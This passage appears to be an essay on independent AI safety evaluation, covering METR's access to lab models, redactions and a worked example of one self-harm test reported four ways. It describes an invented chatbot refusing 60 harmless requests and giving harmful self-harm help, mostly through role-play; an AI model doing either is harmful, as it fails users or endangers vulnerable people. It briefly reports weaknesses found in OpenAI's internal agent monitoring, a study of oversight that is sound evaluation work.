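Outsiders can't check a safety case properly if the evidence is secret, so some laboratories have begun to give evaluators access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Apart from the exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

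In October, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with independent evaluators (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to a Japanese news article (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

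| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who they are | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they may see | Internal tools and systems, much as employees do | Whatever falls within the scope agreed with each |
| What they may publish | Their risk assessments, without a company veto | Their findings, independently |
| What the company may do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

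Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The company likens METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, though bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't ask them to leave.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Readers have to trust METR about this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help other AI developers move faster. For this assessment, it could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described in October. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on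 them. It also published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what is missing.

METR had good reasons to be careful, but it also had some reasons to be polite to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

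Inside access can still reveal problems that no public score would. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks at OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR hasn't verified this.

### One evaluation in four versions

Suppose the makers of the invented chatbot test whether a new version gives harmful help with self-harm. They send it 1,000 harmful requests, 100 of them written as role-play, and 1,000 harmless requests on the same subject, such as questions from students writing about suicide prevention. The chatbot gives harmful help 20 times, 15 of them in response to role-play. Clinicians rate three of the harmful replies as severe, all of them responses to role-play. The chatbot also refuses 60 of the harmless requests.

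The engineers have to decide what to fix, so their version points to the cause:

> We recommend fixing role-play first, because the model failed on 15 of 100 role-play requests, compared with 5 of the 900 others. The previous version failed on 35 of the same 1,000 requests. The linked folder contains all 20 failed replies and the clinicians' comments. We also recommend rerunning each request ten times before changing the model.

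The launch committee needs to know what would happen to customers. The company's records suggest that the product will receive 200 harmful requests of this kind a day, but 30% of them will be role-play, compared with 10% in the test. The expected number of harmful replies a day is:

200 × (0.3 × 15/100 + 0.7 × 5/900) = 9.8

Applying the overall failure rate of 2% would have given only 4. The records also suggest 1,000 harmless requests on the subject a day. In a trial, a filter that blocked role-play about self-harm raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 6% to 11%. The committee would get this version:

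> If we release the chatbot now, we expect about 10 harmful replies a day, two of them severe, and 60 wrongful refusals. With the role-play filter, we expect about one harmful reply and 110 wrongful refusals. These estimates assume that customers keep asking the same kinds of questions.

A regulator has to decide whether the company has kept a promise that fewer than 1% of harmful requests will produce severe failures:

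> The severe failure rate was 0.3% overall (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 0.9%) and 3% for role-play alone. The company chose the requests and paid the clinicians. It did not test other languages, users under 18 or repeated attempts. Your staff may read every reply and rerun the test.

The company has kept its promise as written, but the regulator can see a good reason to ask for a separate limit on role-play. A member of the public mostly needs to know whether to rely on the chatbot:

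> Do not rely on this chatbot in a crisis. Testers who tried to get harmful advice about self-harm succeeded in 20 of 1,000 attempts, mostly through role-play, and three of those 20 replies were severe. We have not tested this version with teenagers.

All four versions end with the same line:

> Test 14 covered chatbot version 3 in English, on adult accounts with normal filters and one attempt per request. The chatbot gave harmful help in 20 of 1,000 cases, including 3 severe ones, and refused 60 of 1,000 harmless requests.

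This line works much like the border of California on the museum's maps. Each group adds the details it needs, but everyone can see that they are discussing the same test. The versions also share a definition of harm and a record of every reply, so if the regulator finds a grading mistake, the company has to correct all four versions. The website that Ghosh and colleagues built is a simpler form of this arrangement.

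The versions must not lead readers to different conclusions about the same fact. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case in which this arguably happened. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more. This mattered because Anthropic treated a doubling as evidence about whether a model had crossed one of its safety thresholds. A company using the four-version design could avoid this problem by letting everyone read all four versions, with only dangerous replies and confidential details removed.

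### The case for a single score

A hospital comparing ten chatbots can quickly sort ten scores, but it would need days to read forty documents. The shared line in the four-version design helps only if laboratories use the same tests. Single scores don't guarantee comparability either. Ghosh and colleagues collected about 102,000 results and found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had a result from only one organisation. In 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, 52% of the results differed by more than 5%, the limit Ghosh and colleagues had set.

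Publishing many results also makes it easier to select a flattering one. Suppose a new model is no safer than the last, and each result has a 5% chance of showing a seemingly significant improvement by luck. With one result, the company has a 5% chance of having an improvement to advertise. With 12 independent results, the chance of at least one is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). The company could prevent this kind of selection by publishing, before the test, a list of the results that each version will contain. This isn't yet common practice. Ghosh and colleagues' database has a field for a link to such a plan, and the field was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

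A long report may also be harder for outsiders to challenge. A critic can rerun a public benchmark and dispute the score, but disputing a safety case may take months and require secret evidence. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that regulators particularly need evidence they can compare and contest. The regulator's version above therefore includes the right to rerun the test.

The best argument for a single score is that people notice it, and food labels provide some evidence for this. *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (Dubois et al., 2021) tested four kinds of label in 60 French supermarkets. The most effective was Nutri-Score, which grades each food with one letter from A to E. It increased purchases of the healthiest third of products by 14% but didn't reduce purchases of the least healthy ones. The labels' effects were on average 17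 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies.

The evidence on restaurant grades is weaker than it first appeared. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning then fell by 20%. But *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho and colleagues, 2019) found similar falls in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades appeared, so admissions would have fallen anyway.

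Publishing several results could weaken the pressure on an AI company, much as having several rankings weakened it on business schools. However, Yu and colleagues warn that a measure can suit researchers, companies and journalists but leave out what matters most to the people affected. They think this happened with measures of fairness.

The crash-test institute keeps most of the benefits of both approaches. It publishes a rating for each test and gives its highest award only to cars that meet a minimum on every test the award covers, so a strong result in one test can't make up for a weak one in another. Carmakers want the award. A safety benchmark could do the same by publishing a result for each kind of harm and a single pass for models that meet every minimum. The invented chatbot might fail because of role-play alone, which would be easy to report, and its company would struggle to explain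 the failure away. Somebody would still have to set the minimums, and a company that had passed would have less reason to keep improving.
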